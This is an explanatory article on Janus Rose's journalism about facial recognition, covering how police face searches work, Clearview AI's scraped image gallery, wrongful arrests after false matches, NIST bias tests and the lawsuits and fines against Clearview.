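# Janus Rose's reporting on facial recognition, Clearview AI and police surveillance

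## Janus Rose's work and how a police face search runs

Janus Rose is a writer, researcher and educator in New York who reports on how information technology affects activists and marginalized people. From 2019 she worked as a senior editor at Motherboard, VICE Media's technology site, and she has since contributed to the news site 404 Media and to Aftermath. Her subjects include facial recognition, software that compares images of faces to estimate whether they show the same person. Police use it to identify unknown people in photographs, and Rose opened a 2020 essay on algorithms and political power with an example of this.

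### The articles, and who wrote them

Motherboard hired Rose in July 2019 to cover "algorithmic justice, labor, and resilience", as Thompson (2019) reported in *Vice-owned Motherboard makes two new hires*. She had already covered technology and privacy for more than a decade, for outlets including The New Yorker, Slate and The Verge. She also researched the effects of machine learning on activists and marginalized communities, according to *Janus Rose*, a profile from Pioneer Works, the arts organization where she held a technology residency. Aftermath's *Janus Rose* describes her journalism in nearly the same terms.

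Two articles relevant to faces and policing are certainly by Rose, and both are first-person essays that argue a position. Rose (2019), *I'm a trans woman*, published in Dazed on February 12, 2019, objected to automated gender recognition, software that infers a person's gender from their appearance. She also criticized a face dataset that researchers had built from trans people's YouTube videos without their consent, and dismissed claims that a computer can spot a likely criminal by face. Her longer essay, "Algorithms Are Automating Fascism. Here's How We Fight Back", appeared in VICE Magazine's Algorithms issue in the second half of 2020. Rose interviewed Meredith Whittaker, a co-founder of the AI Now Institute, and others for the essay, but she wrote it to make a case. *The State of AI Ethics Report (January 2021)* summarized the essay and names Rose as its author.

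Motherboard also ran four news reports on neighboring subjects. Rose's authorship of these is unconfirmed, so the credit for them belongs to the site:

- In June 2020, VICE's *Over 1,000 AI Experts Condemn Racist Algorithms That Claim to Predict Crime* covered a public letter against a forthcoming paper. The paper's authors claimed to predict from a photograph of a face, with 80 percent accuracy, whether someone would commit a crime. The publisher, Springer Nature, told Motherboard that it had rejected the paper.
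- In August 2020, VICE's *This map lets you report landlords using tech to screw over tenants* described a website for logging surveillance in rented housing. The project grew out of a dispute in Brooklyn, where 136 tenants protested against a landlord's plan to replace key fobs with facial recognition. The landlord dropped the plan.
- In December 2022, VICE's *Facial Recognition Researcher Left a Trans Database Exposed for Years* returned to the dataset that Rose had criticized in Dazed. It held more than a million images from videos by 38 people, and an audit found that the researchers had left the full videos in an unprotected online folder until 2021.
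- In January 2023, VICE's *Meet The Spy Tech Companies Helping Landlords Evict People* examined two companies, Teman and Reliant Safety, that market surveillance systems to landlords as a way to catch tenants breaking their leases.

Rose's 2020 essay mentions Clearview AI, which automatically copied faces in bulk from social media into a database that police can search, as one example among many. Other Motherboard reporters also covered the company. VICE's topic page *facial recognition software* lists a story about the file Clearview kept on the story's writer and another about a breach of the company's customer list. Outside contributors also wrote about facial recognition for VICE, including the University of Washington researcher Os Keyes, who traced the history of biometric surveillance at the border in *Our Face Recognition Nightmare Began Decades Ago. Now It's Expanding*.

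Rose's more recent work has mostly been about other subjects. Her VICE articles from October 2023 to February 2024 include pieces on chatbots, deepfakes and a Canadian plan to ban a hacking gadget. Her nine articles on 404 Media's *Janus Rose* page include one about a New York party where trans people learned to become less visible online. None of them is about police face searches.

Some of the face technology Rose writes about is not facial recognition in the strict sense. In the Dazed essay, she treats gender recognition as a branch of it. *Facial Recognition Technology* (2026), a Congressional Research Service briefing for the US Congress, notes that usage varies and describes a common distinction between recognition and "facial analysis", which estimates traits such as age or sex without identifying anyone. A police search has the narrower aim of identifying the person.

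### From a photograph to a name

Rose's VICE essay opens with a standoff in early August 2020, when more than 50 New York police officers surrounded the apartment of Derrick Ingram, a Black Lives Matter activist. They accused Ingram of shouting through a bullhorn into an officer's ear at a protest in June. Video of the standoff showed an officer holding a paper dossier. Based on the dossier, Rose reported that the department had targeted Ingram using facial recognition and a photograph from his Instagram page.

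Most people know facial recognition from unlocking their phones, which is a much easier task than a police search. A phone performs one-to-one verification, checking the face in front of it against one stored image of its owner. Police looking for an unknown person run a one-to-many search, which compares one face with every image in a database. The same software can do both, but a police search may involve tens of millions of comparisons, any of which could be wrong.

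The search begins with a probe image, the photograph of the unknown person. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group that campaigns for bans on facial recognition, lists the usual sources in its guide *Face Recognition*: social media, security and traffic cameras, and pictures that officers take in the street. Agencies generally do not require a warrant, and many do not even require officers to suspect the person of a crime.

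Software then finds the face in the picture, straightens it, crops it and shrinks it. According to the National Academies' *Facial Recognition Technology* (2024), an expert review of the field, a phone photograph may measure 3,000 by 4,000 pixels, but typical systems work on squares between 112 and 256 pixels wide. At that size, skin pores and individual hairs are lost, and often scars and moles too.

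Next the software computes a faceprint, a list of numbers that represents the face in every later step. (The National Academies prefer the term "template", because a fingerprint is an image and a faceprint is a set of numbers derived from one.) A neural network computes this list. Its first layer takes many different weighted averages of the pixels to detect coarse patterns, and each further layer turns the previous layer's output into something more abstract, until the last layer produces the list. Developers train the network on many photographs of the same people in different light, at different angles and ages, so that it produces similar lists for pictures of the same person and dissimilar lists for pictures of different people. In 2014 researchers at Facebook showed how well this could work, using between 800 and 1,200 photographs of each of 4,030 people. Over the following decade the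 industry largely abandoned its older hand-designed methods.

A faceprint is not anonymous. An engineer can, with some difficulty, turn one back into a picture that somewhat resembles the original face, so anyone who stores faceprints has to guard them much as they would the photographs.

The system then compares the probe's faceprint with those in the gallery, the database of identified faces. Many galleries consist of mugshots, which police take at arrest, before any court has ruled on guilt. Others draw on driver's license photos. EFF reports that the FBI's main database holds more than 30 million face records, and that a specialist FBI unit can also access more than 400 million non-criminal photographs held by state motor vehicle departments and the State Department. The software gives each pair of faceprints a similarity score, often from 0 to 1. Even two pictures of the same person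 taken on the same day will not match perfectly, because the light, expression or tilt of the head will differ slightly, so someone has to decide how high a score must be to count as a possible match.

### Where to set the threshold

That decision takes the form of a similarity threshold, the lowest score that counts as a possible match. Many systems return every face above it as a list of candidates, ranked from highest score to lowest.

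Suppose police search for a man whose mugshot is in the gallery, but their probe image is blurred, so his mugshot scores only 0.81. Two strangers who resemble him score 0.86 and 0.78. With the threshold at 0.9, the search returns nobody and misses him, which is a false negative. At 0.8, it finds him but also returns a stranger, ranked above him. The stranger is a false match, a result that links the probe image to the wrong person. At 0.75, the search returns the other stranger as well. Lowering the threshold lets in true matches that scored low because of a bad photograph, but it also lets in lookalikes, because the software has only the score to tell them apart.

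Better photographs reduce the problem by widening the gap between the two groups of scores. *Powerful AI is making facial recognition better at identifying you* (Asari, 2026) lists poor lighting, awkward angles, extreme expressions and concealment among the conditions that still cause trouble. A picture from a street camera may well combine several of them.

A larger gallery also produces more false matches. If a fraction *f* of comparisons between different people score above the threshold, a search of *N* strangers' faces will produce, on average, *N* × *f* false matches. beSpacific's *Facial Recognition Is Spreading Everywhere*, an excerpt from an article in the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum, gives best-case rates for checking a traveler against a passport photograph: about two false negatives in 1,000, and less than one false positive in a million. Those rates are superb for a border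 gate, but at one false positive in a million, a single search of 30 million faces would return about 30 wrong people. An operator can reduce that number by raising the threshold, but the search will then miss more correct matches.

Defenders of the technology can cite accuracy figures that may seem to conflict with this arithmetic. The National Academies report that with the leading algorithms of 2023, 99.9 percent of searches in a database of 12 million mugshot identities return the correct entry. The result is real and impressive, but it depends on standardized photographs of cooperative subjects, and accuracy falls sharply without them. It also measures only whether the system finds a person who is in the database. The person in a probe image may never have been arrested or photographed by any agency, in which case the only correct result is an empty list.

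The FBI has said that its system places the right person among the top 50 candidates 85 percent of the time, but EFF points out that this holds only when that person is in the database. If the person is not in the database, the search may still return candidates, and all of them will be wrong.

How strict a match threshold should be depends on how much harm each kind of error causes. A strict threshold makes sense for a phone because unlocking for a stranger is worse than failing to recognize the owner. EFF argues that a search of mugshots should likewise keep false matches as rare as possible, since an innocent person may go to jail. A detective could reasonably reply that a missed match may mean losing the suspect, while an analyst can review a list of candidates and reject the wrong ones. The argument for returning more candidates therefore depends on how reliably the analyst can do this.

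### Review and the investigative lead

Human review is the weakest step in the search. According to research that EFF cites, people without specialized training are wrong about half the time when they judge whether a candidate is the person in the probe image, and few systems have specialists to narrow the list. The task is hard because the software has already selected the faces in the gallery that look most like the probe.

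Trained examiners can rule out a candidate when a mole or scar shows in one photograph but not the other, which the software mostly cannot do. They want large, sharp images so that they can see such details. A blurred still from a security camera shows few of them, yet this is the kind of image on which the software most needs checking.

If a candidate passes review, investigators receive the name as a lead. A lead is a reason to look into someone, such as by asking where they were or finding a witness who knows them. Even with a high score, it does not establish that they are the person in the photograph, because the score measures only how similar two images are. Police have to find evidence of identity outside the search.

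In the VICE essay, Rose argues that algorithmic systems reproduce the outlook of the institutions that build and use them. She applies this to face searches as well as to predictive policing, software that uses past crime records to forecast where crime will happen or who will commit it. Sharper images, stricter thresholds and trained reviewers would all help police identify the right person, but in her view even a search that never erred could be used to single out protesters and the communities that police already watch most closely. Because she thinks software updates would not fix the cause, she looks for remedies in protest, sabotage, refusal to build such tools and change inside the institutions themselves.

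## Clearview AI's photographs and their use by police and federal agencies

Police search galleries of mugshots and license photographs taken by the state. Clearview AI, a company based in New York, built its gallery by scraping (copying in bulk) photographs from the internet, so it can include people who have never dealt with the police or heard of the company.

### Building the gallery

According to *In re: Clearview AI, Inc. Consumer Privacy Litigation*, a federal appeals court opinion (Hamilton, 2026), Clearview collects pictures from public websites, including social media accounts, and computes a faceprint for each face, which the opinion calls a "facial vector." When an officer submits a probe image, the search returns the other photographs of that person in the database, each with a link to the site where Clearview found it.

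Police record a person's name when they take a mugshot, but a Clearview result comes with a web page, from which the officer has to work out who the person is. Hamilton writes that a search can also reveal personal relationships and political and religious affiliations, depending on where the photographs were taken. Police galleries hold more than mugshots. According to the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, the New York Police Department (NYPD) has searched juvenile arrest photos of children as young as 11 and pictures from pistol permits. Someone who has never been arrested or applied for a permit could still reasonably expect to be absent from these government files, but not from Clearview's.

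Clearview's gallery has grown more than twentyfold in six years. Fortune (2020) put it at 3 billion images in March 2020, scraped from Facebook, Instagram and other networks. Clearview announced 20 billion in March 2022, according to IAPP's *Clearview AI now features 20 billion facial images* (2022). Chief executive Hoan Ton-That said the total had reached 50 billion by June 2024, in Biometric Update's *Clearview facial recognition searches double, database reaches 50B images*. The latest figure, more than 70 billion, comes from the company description on Biometric Update's *Clearview AI* page. These totals do not show how many people Clearview can identify, because one person may appear in hundreds of images.

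A larger gallery is more likely to contain the person police want, and to contain several pictures of them, one of which may share the probe's angle and lighting. But it also contains more people who could be mistaken for them. Even at the border gate's rate of one false positive in a million, a search of 70 billion images would return about 70,000 wrong pictures. To be usable, Clearview needs a far stricter threshold or has to show officers only the highest-ranked matches.

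Fortune recounts that hackers stole Clearview's client list in February 2020 and that BuzzFeed News then reported on it. The list included 2,200 law enforcement agencies, Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) and the Justice Department. Clearview's early clients also included Walmart and the NBA. Plaintiffs in the case before Hamilton alleged that Clearview had also given access to political allies, including certain members of Congress. By March 2022 IAPP counted 3,100 US law enforcement clients. Police had run 2 million searches by June 2024, double the number a year earlier.

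Some of these customers have attracted little notice. Pipitone reported in *BNA Police Have Used Clearview AI Facial Recognition Since 2020* that Nashville's airport police have used Clearview since May 2020. Biometric Update's *Clearview AI tops 40 billion reference images in facial recognition database* summarizes a Time article that reported that 18 Ukrainian government agencies have used Clearview to identify more than 230,000 Russian soldiers.

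### Rose's one sentence, and the siege in New York

Rose's VICE essay mentions Clearview in a single sentence, which introduces Fawkes, a tool for hiding photographs from facial recognition systems. She calls the company "the facial recognition firm revealed to be scraping face images from social media sites". She does not mention it in her account of either of the two arrests that open the essay. The New York Times and BuzzFeed News did most of the reporting that exposed Clearview. The Times's January 2020 exposé prompted the lawsuits against the company, and BuzzFeed News identified its customers.

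That omission was right in the case of Derrick Ingram, the activist whose apartment police surrounded on August 7, 2020. Gothamist's *NYPD Used Facial Recognition Technology In Siege* reported that month that a police spokesperson had confirmed investigators used facial recognition. The dossier, which included what looked like Ingram's Instagram photo, was an "Informational Lead Report" from the department's Facial Identification Section. The spokesperson said that the department compares stills from surveillance video with "a pool of lawfully possessed arrest photos", and that nobody had ever been arrested on a computer match alone.

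An Instagram picture is neither a surveillance still nor an arrest photo, and the department did not answer when Gothamist asked about this. Officers may have used the picture as the probe image, which is how Rose seems to read the dossier. They may have searched a gallery that included Instagram photographs, possibly Clearview's, since BuzzFeed had found that the NYPD used the service often. Or they may have identified Ingram some other way and added a clear picture to the dossier afterwards. The photograph of the dossier does not show which of these happened, and no public evidence places Clearview in the case.

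The NYPD maintained that Ingram's bullhorn had temporarily damaged an officer's hearing and that this was an assault. According to the criminal complaint, the officer confirmed that Ingram was the person who had yelled in her ear, so the case did not rest on facial recognition software. Joseph Giacalone, a retired NYPD detective sergeant, told Gothamist that the alleged offense gave the department grounds to use it. Albert Fox Cahn, who directed the Surveillance Technology Oversight Project (S.T.O.P.), a privacy group, replied that police would never have responded on that scale if the message had not opposed the NYPD.

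Cahn objects more to the police response than to the search, and Manhattan's district attorney, Cy Vance, partly agreed about the response. Vance reduced the charge from felony to misdemeanor assault and called the way police had gone about the arrest "disproportionate to the alleged offense", according to TheGrio's *Charges dropped against BLM leader accused of assaulting NYPD cop* (2020), whose headline wrongly says the charges had been dropped. *Black activist targeted military style NYPD siege files federal lawsuit* reports that prosecutors dropped the misdemeanor charge in the spring of 2021. Ingram sued in federal court that November, accusing the police of lying about having a warrant, among other things, according to Black America Web's *Black Activist Allegedly Targeted In NYPD Raid Files Federal Lawsuit* (2021).

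### The arrest in Miami

Rose's other case does involve Clearview, though she wrote only that police had used "a facial recognition tool". A local television station had the details, in NBC 6's *Miami Police Used Facial Recognition Technology in Protesters Arrest*. Police accused Oriana Albornoz, 25, of throwing two rocks at an officer during a protest on May 30, 2020, and injuring his leg with one of them. They used Clearview to find her, and arrested her about a month later for battery on a police officer. (Rose dates the arrest to the month in which she was writing, after the Ingram siege, which is too late.)

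The arrest report did not mention the software, only that police had identified Albornoz "through investigative means". Her lawyer, Mike Gottlieb, had assumed that police ran an ordinary photo lineup until he learned about Clearview from the station's reporters. A defense lawyer who doesn't know about a search cannot ask what probe image the police used, who else the software returned, or whether a witness had seen the result before naming anyone.

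Miami's policy bars officers from using facial recognition to surveil people engaged in "constitutionally protected activities" such as protest. Assistant Chief Armando Aguilar told NBC 6 that police could not use the tool on someone protesting peacefully, but that throwing rocks at officers is a crime and the department had made several arrests of people it accused of violence or damage at the protests. The policy also requires monthly audits and a log of every search, and it does not treat a match alone as probable cause. NBC 6 found the policy much more detailed than those of other South Florida departments that used the technology.

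According to police, officers followed their rule. But the rule depends on whether the person committed a crime, and officers decide that before they search, on evidence that may be thin. The video that police gave NBC 6 shows Albornoz throwing something, but it is hard to tell what. The incident report cites body-camera footage of the moment, which the department did not hand over. Albornoz had pleaded not guilty when the station published its report.

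Ton-That told NBC 6 that Clearview was for "after-the-crime investigations to help identify criminal suspects", not for surveilling protests. An attack on a police officer fits that description well enough, but other Miami searches fit it less well. Reason's *Miami Police Used Clearview AI Facial Recognition in Arrest of Homeless Man* describes one in which officers identified a man who would not give his name. Prosecutors quickly dropped the case because the officer lacked probable cause for the arrest. Miami police ran more than 3,000 Clearview searches, according to BuzzFeed documents cited in Atlas of Surveillance's *Miami Police Department* entry.

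### Protesters in the New York police records

Amnesty International and S.T.O.P. published much better evidence about New York in November 2025, drawn from more than 2,700 NYPD records. Amnesty had requested the records in September 2020, the department refused, and a court ordered their release in 2022. Amnesty's *USA: Amnesty International, S.T.O.P. Lawsuit Reveals NYPD Surveillance Abuses* summarizes the findings.

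On June 5, 2020, officers used facial recognition to identify a Black Lives Matter protester who had written "cops should die" on social media. That February they had apparently identified and arrested someone over graffiti reading "FTP", short for "fuck the police". In April they ran searches on two singers because of the content of their music video. At the Times Square New Year's Eve celebration in 2019, they searched for two men after someone complained that the pair were not dancing and that one had yelled into a phone in a Middle Eastern language. Another record, from June 3, 2020, concerns a "controversial protestor on twitter". Officers acknowledged that there was no threat or emergency but decided to keep monitoring the person's accounts. Amnesty does not say that they searched for the person's face.

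Both groups campaign for a ban and picked these examples from a large set, so the examples cannot show how common such searches were. A detective might defend the June 5 search because a post about dead police officers can be a threat, even if Amnesty is right to call this one hyperbole. The search over the dancing complaint is much harder to defend. The NYPD had said publicly that it ran face searches to find leads in cases like shootings and robberies, and that it did not use them to pick out individuals at rallies or in a crowd. But at least some of these searches began because of something a person had said or because a stranger felt uneasy.

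The records also bear on the Instagram puzzle. According to Amnesty, NYPD officers worked with the US Marshals Service to obtain the services of a "controversial facial recognition firm", which Amnesty does not name, for surveillance of a private Instagram account, against department policy. The Legal Aid Society (2025), which represents poor New Yorkers, had made a similar complaint to the department's inspector general that August, saying police had relied on matches from outside their approved photo repository, sometimes through a covert unit of the Intelligence Division and sometimes by having another city agency do what the NYPD could not. If that is right, the spokesperson's "pool of lawfully possessed arrest photos" did not fully describe where New York's matches come from.

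### Immigration agents

Federal immigration agencies are now among Clearview's most important customers. ICE was on the client list that leaked in 2020. By February 2026 it held a $9.2 million contract, and Customs and Border Protection (CBP) signed its own agreement that month, according to ID Tech Wire's *U.S. Customs and Border Protection signs Clearview AI deal for tactical targeting* (2026). The CBP agreement covers "tactical targeting" and "strategic counter-network analysis", which seem quite different from identifying suspects after a crime, the use Ton-That described in 2020.

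The Bureau of Indian Affairs published a notice seeking six facial recognition accounts for missing-person investigations. In *Clearview AI operational at BIA months before new facial recognition procurement*, Kimery (2026) found from the bureau's records that it had already been running Clearview AI for months.

Agents also scan faces in the street, mostly with Mobile Fortify, a smartphone app. An agent photographs someone, and the app searches for the face in several government databases rather than in Clearview's collection. Techdirt's *ICE Using Repurposed Border Facial Recognition Tech To ID Protesters* (2025) described the technology's move from border checkpoints to city streets in July 2025, with activists as well as migrants among the targets. In early 2026 agents used the app in Minnesota during Operation Metro Surge, a deployment of thousands of officers that led to 4,000 arrests,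 by the city of Minneapolis's estimate. In the opinion piece *Black Migrants Bear Brunt of ICE's Facial Recognition Push*, Gurmu, Opoti and Mohamed (2026) argue that the app turned immigration enforcement into a dragnet that reaches citizens too.

Miami police had an alleged crime and a picture and looked for a name, whereas an agent using Mobile Fortify starts with a person who is present and looks for a reason to hold or release them. ICE wants local police to be able to do the same. Joseph Cox, who covered Clearview for Motherboard and now writes for 404 Media, obtained the plan through a records request. He reported in *ICE’s Plan to Let Cops Around the Country Scan Faces* (2026) that potentially more than a thousand agencies would get an app that checks a person's immigration status from their face. Two weeks later, Anderson (2026) reported for NPR in *Some local police have access to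 an ICE facial recognition app* that some departments already had it.

Face searches can also be combined with other personal data. ICE staff can use smartphone location data alongside facial recognition apps, according to a leaked document published by 404 Media and summarized in Cushing and Masnick's *Clearview stories*. Lacsina's *This AI can search the web and piece together your life* reported in September 2026 that Clearview is testing a tool that extends a face match into a search for possible addresses, employers, aliases, associates and social accounts. If the match were wrong, the search would return a stranger's details. Something similar has already happened, according to ID Tech Wire's *Clearview AI* page, which describes search results that showed a different man and his family, which Homeland Security databases then linked to a person named Sant.

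### "Public images"

Clearview argues that its images are public and that its searches help police solve crimes, identify suspects and bring justice to victims. The company's figure of 2 million searches gives only limited support to the claim about solving crimes, because it measures use. Nobody has published how many of those searches led to the right person or to a conviction, though some surely did. The claim that the images are public is accurate, but it doesn't address the plaintiffs' objection, which is to the analysis. Hamilton notes that they did not allege hacking or trickery, only the scraping and analysis of photographs already on the open web. A person who posts a holiday picture lets anyone who comes across the page see it, but that doesn't mean they have agreed to be findable by face.

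Karl Ricanek, a computer scientist at the University of North Carolina Wilmington, used much the same defense for a far smaller collection, the dataset of trans people's YouTube videos that Rose had criticized in 2019. In the VICE report on the exposed files, Ricanek told Motherboard that the project was about national security, because a terrorist might take hormones to get past face recognition at a border. The university's ethics board had not required an application because the images came from a public website. Ricanek also claimed to have written to everyone whose contact details the team could find, and said that nobody who replied had refused. Os Keyes and Jeanie Austin, who audited the project, found no trace of such requests in the university's emails, which Ricanek blamed on a change of computer systems. Chase Ross, whose videos were in the set, told Motherboard, "I'm literally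 shocked right now". The border scenario is weak, since Motherboard found no case of anyone trying it. Ricanek's better argument was that researchers have to work with the people building these systems if the systems are to work properly for minorities. That supports including trans people in the research, but it doesn't explain why the team could not have waited for their consent.

### What courts and regulators have done

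The most concrete limit on Clearview in the United States is its May 2022 settlement with the American Civil Liberties Union. The ACLU had sued under Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act, an unusually strong state law on the private use of faceprints and similar data. Clearview accepted a permanent ban on giving private parties access to its database except in compliance with that act, and had to let Illinois residents opt out. The settlement closed the private market, which had included Walmart and the NBA, but not the federal one. According to Hamilton, Clearview's customers since then have been government agencies and their contractors.

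A separate class action, on behalf of everyone in the country whose face is or was in the database, led to a more unusual settlement. Clearview could not afford a large payment, so the lawyers agreed that the class would receive the value of a 23 percent stake in the company if it went public or was sold. A court-appointed settlement master could instead sell the stake or demand 17 percent of the company's revenue since the settlement's final approval. People whose privacy Clearview had allegedly violated would have profited from its success. None of the eight original class representatives accepted these terms, and the lead lawyers replaced them with four people who did.

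The Seventh Circuit threw out the approval of this settlement on July 13, 2026, and sent the case back to the district court, because no representative of the people who would receive the least had agreed to the split. Illinois residents would have received ten shares each, residents of California, New York and Virginia five, and everyone else one. The judges saw no inherent problem in paying the class with equity or in letting Clearview carry on as before. They reasoned that an order to stop would almost certainly have required a trial, which the class might have lost and which might have used up the company's money before it paid anyone.

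Italy fined Clearview €20 million in 2022, and the Dutch authority later fined it €30.5 million, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. Britain's Information Commissioner fined it £7.5 million in May 2022 and issued an enforcement notice over the scraping of UK residents' images, according to the ICO's *UK Upper Tribunal hands down judgment on Clearview AI Inc* (2025). Clearview has since disputed that British law applies to it, and a tribunal agreed in 2023 that the Commissioner had no jurisdiction. The Upper Tribunal reversed that ruling in October 2025 but did not decide whether the fine should stand, according to RPC's *US-based Clearview AI is caught by the reach of UK data protection* (2026). It gave Clearview permission to appeal that December, the ICO reported.

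The Court of Appeal held a three-day hearing on the case from October 19, 2026. British data protection law applies to a foreign company if its processing relates to monitoring the behavior of people in the UK, and Clearview argues that its technology does not monitor behavior. It also argues that a deletion order could end its business, according to *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring* (Burt, 2026). Clearview's fallback argument is that any monitoring is done by its clients, who are foreign police and security agencies outside the law's scope. This account comes from *Clearview AI faces Court of Appeal test of 7.5m pound UK fine* (Rijo, 2026), which draws on a court filing by Privacy International, a charity opposing Clearview. The charity responds that only states can claim the protection given to states, and that a private company does not gain it by selling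 to them. It also argues that if the judges find that Clearview itself monitors people, both the fallback argument and the appeal fail.

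## Errors, bias and Rose's case that accuracy is not enough

Suppose, for illustration, that police search a gallery of 10 million people for a man who isn't in it, using software that wrongly matches two strangers once in every million comparisons. The search makes 10 million comparisons, so it returns 10 false matches on average. The chance that it returns none is roughly one in 22,000. To reduce the risk of any false match to one search in a thousand, the software would have to make no more than one mistake in every 10 billion comparisons.

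The last two figures come from the formula 1 − (1 − *f*)^*N*, which gives the probability of at least one false match, where *f* is the false match rate for each comparison and *N* is the number of people in the gallery. The formula and its limits appear in *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* (2025), published by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US agency that tests facial recognition software. The formula applies to software that compares the probe image with each gallery entry separately, as many products do. Other products adjust each score to the rest of the gallery or search an index, and some of these keep false matches roughly level as the gallery grows. Police systems have also traditionally returned a fixed number of candidates, however low their scores, so a search for someone outside the gallery always produces false matches.

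### The known wrongful arrests

A false match leads to an arrest only if an officer acts on it. Rose's VICE essay mentions such an arrest, of a Black man in Detroit. She called it the first to become public and "almost certainly just the tip of the iceberg". According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes*, police identified the man, Robert Williams, after running a facial recognition search on an image from a store's surveillance video, in which a shadow obscured the thief's face. They had no eyewitness, so they showed the video to an employee of the store's insurance company, who picked Williams out of a set of photographs. Police did not investigate his alibi. James Craig, Detroit's police chief at the time, called it "sloppy, sloppy investigative work".

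Rose was right that Williams's wrongful arrest was one of many. Yu and Wessler, of the ACLU, name 14 people whom US police wrongly arrested after a false match. Police arrested two of them, Nijeer Parks in New Jersey and Michael Oliver in Detroit, in 2019, before Williams's arrest in January 2020. At least two more men belong on the list: Jason Vernau, who spent three days in a Miami jail over a check fraud charge in 2024, according to the AI Incident Database, and Alain Vizcay Osorio, who was arrested in Kentucky the same year. That brings the total to at least 16 people, most of them Black.

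Sixteen is small next to the 2,878 arrests that the NYPD made with the help of facial recognition in its first five years of using it, but nobody can work out an error rate from these figures, because the 16 are only the cases that came to light. A defendant may never learn that police ran a search, and the Miami protester's lawyer nearly didn't find out.

In many of the known cases, an ordinary check would have caught the software's mistake. Detroit police arrested Porcha Woodruff for a carjacking when she was eight months pregnant, although the suspect in the surveillance footage was not pregnant. Parks's accusers did not wait for DNA and fingerprint results that would have pointed to someone else. Angela Lipps, a Tennessee grandmother, spent nearly six months in jail over a bank fraud in North Dakota, a state she had never visited. She lost her home and is now suing the city of Fargo and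 a detective for $10 million, according to TechSpot's *Grandmother jailed for six months after facial recognition mistake* (2026).

The case of Kimberlee Williams, who lived in Oklahoma, shows how a lead can turn into an identification as people pass it along. A bank investigator sent a picture of a fraud suspect in Maryland to Crimedex, an email list for police and private investigators. Someone on the list ran a face search and replied with Williams's name. The investigator told police in one county that the name came from facial recognition software, but told police in two others only that the suspect was "recognized". Detectives compared the photographs by eye, thought the two women looked alike, and applied for a warrant without telling the court about the search. Williams spent six months in jail, although she had never been to Maryland and her social media posts carried Oklahoma location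 tags.

Witnesses don't necessarily catch the software's mistakes. Yu and Wessler attribute at least seven of the arrests to photo lineups that the search had tainted. The software picks someone who resembles the suspect, and police then show a witness that person's photo among photos of people who look less like the suspect. A witness who chooses the lookalike seems to confirm the match, but is mostly repeating the software's comparison from memory.

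This matters in the dispute over Robert Dillon, whom police arrested in August 2024 over an attempt to lure a child from a Florida McDonald's. Dillon told officers he had been more than 300 miles away, and he joined an ACLU lawsuit against the police in June 2026, according to CBS News' *Florida man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone" AI facial recognition* (2026). Police reply that they did not rely on the software alone, because two witnesses picked his photograph out of a group of similar ones, Biometric Update reports. If his photograph was in that group because of the search, the two identifications are weaker evidence than they seem.

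Few police officials defend arresting someone on a match alone. Jacksonville's sheriff, T.K. Waters, said he would probably throw an officer out of his office for offering a match alone as probable cause. Police policy in Florence, Kentucky, treated matches only as leads, but Osorio accuses a Florence detective of relying on nothing but a match. In November 2026 a federal judge refused to dismiss his suit. The judge ruled that the Constitution forbids an arrest based on "nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI", according to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026). The court has not yet decided whether Osorio was arrested on that basis.

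### What the government tests found

Uneven error rates are one possible reason why most of the people on the list are Black. According to NIST's *FRTE Demographics*, the agency measures these rates by counting how often software wrongly matches high-quality portraits of two different people of the same sex, age group and region of birth. Region of birth stands in for race. NIST sets each product's threshold so that its overall false match rate is three in 100,000.

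False match rates differ widely between demographic groups. In the March 2025 results, the Federation of American Scientists found that the top-performing software produced a false match about once in 15,000 comparisons for Eastern European men aged 35 to 50, and about once in 50 for West African women over 65. Across the ten best products, the rate for West Africans averaged about 23 times the rate for Eastern Europeans, and the rate for women averaged 4.6 times the rate for men. Some of the gap may be noise, because the narrowest groups have the least data, and some may come from photographs filed under the wrong name. Failures to match two pictures of the same person vary much less between groups.

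The software industry usually answers that these rates are tiny. The Security Industry Association's *What NIST Data Shows About Facial Recognition and Demographics* cites a product with a false match rate of 0.1 percent for Black women, ten times its rate for white men but still only one in a thousand. That might be tolerable for unlocking a phone, but in a police search the rate applies to every comparison, so a gallery that included 100,000 Black women would yield about 100 false matches for a Black woman who was not among them.

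*The Critics Were Wrong*, from the think tank ITIF, offers a better reply: NIST found some highly accurate search software whose differences in false matches between groups were too small to detect. NIST's more recent guide includes a test in which one product returned false matches for East Asian women about 200 times as often as for Eastern European women, while another kept every group within about three times the Eastern European women's rate. (The gallery held more than three times as many East Asian women as Eastern European women, which explains a little of the 200-fold difference.) A police department that chooses its software carefully could avoid much of the disparity, at least with good photographs.

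Police often don't have good photographs. NIST says its 2019 study of demographic differences used 18.27 million images, none of them from video surveillance or scraped from social media. Software misses more matches even when conditions are only slightly worse than ideal. The best software for comparing mugshots misses a true match about once in 500 attempts, but about once in 30 when it matches a kiosk picture to a visa photo, and conditions at a kiosk are still much better than those for a street camera. False matches can also become more common. In a June 2026 talk, *Face Recognition: A Solved Problem?*, Patrick Grother of NIST showed that a face only 32 pixels by 24 can get a high score against a stranger's, and that both kinds of error increase as the head turns away from the camera.

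It is much harder to say whether the disparity between groups also grows. Measuring it would take a large collection of surveillance images of known people whose age, sex and race are recorded, and the Federation of American Scientists says that none exists. The federation cites some evidence that the disparity widens as the task gets harder. NIST replies to critics of its clean photographs that false matches already differ by group in good portraits, and that poor portraits may widen or narrow the difference depending on the software. The 23-fold figure is good evidence that the problem is real, but it does not measure the disparity in searches of street-camera footage.

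### "Computational ideology"

In her VICE essay, Rose acknowledges that the datasets used to train facial recognition often contain mostly white faces, which leads to more misidentification of people with darker skin. The usual remedy is to bring more varied people and data into the field. Rose argues in three steps that this leaves the main problem untouched.

Rose starts with the word "bias", which she says describes more than flawed technology. She calls it "a kind of computational ideology" in which software encodes the worldviews that keep society unequal, including white supremacy, patriarchy and transphobia.

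Rose traces those worldviews to the people and institutions that build and use the software. Meredith Whittaker told her that an algorithm may reproduce racism, but that the racism lies in who gets to design and apply these systems, and on whom. Rose's example is White Collar Crime Risk Zones, a 2017 project that imitates predictive policing but forecasts insider trading and employment discrimination. It shows that hotspots depend on which crimes and communities the police pay attention to. The project's co-creator Francis Tseng said predictive policing algorithms are biased "because policing is racially biased".

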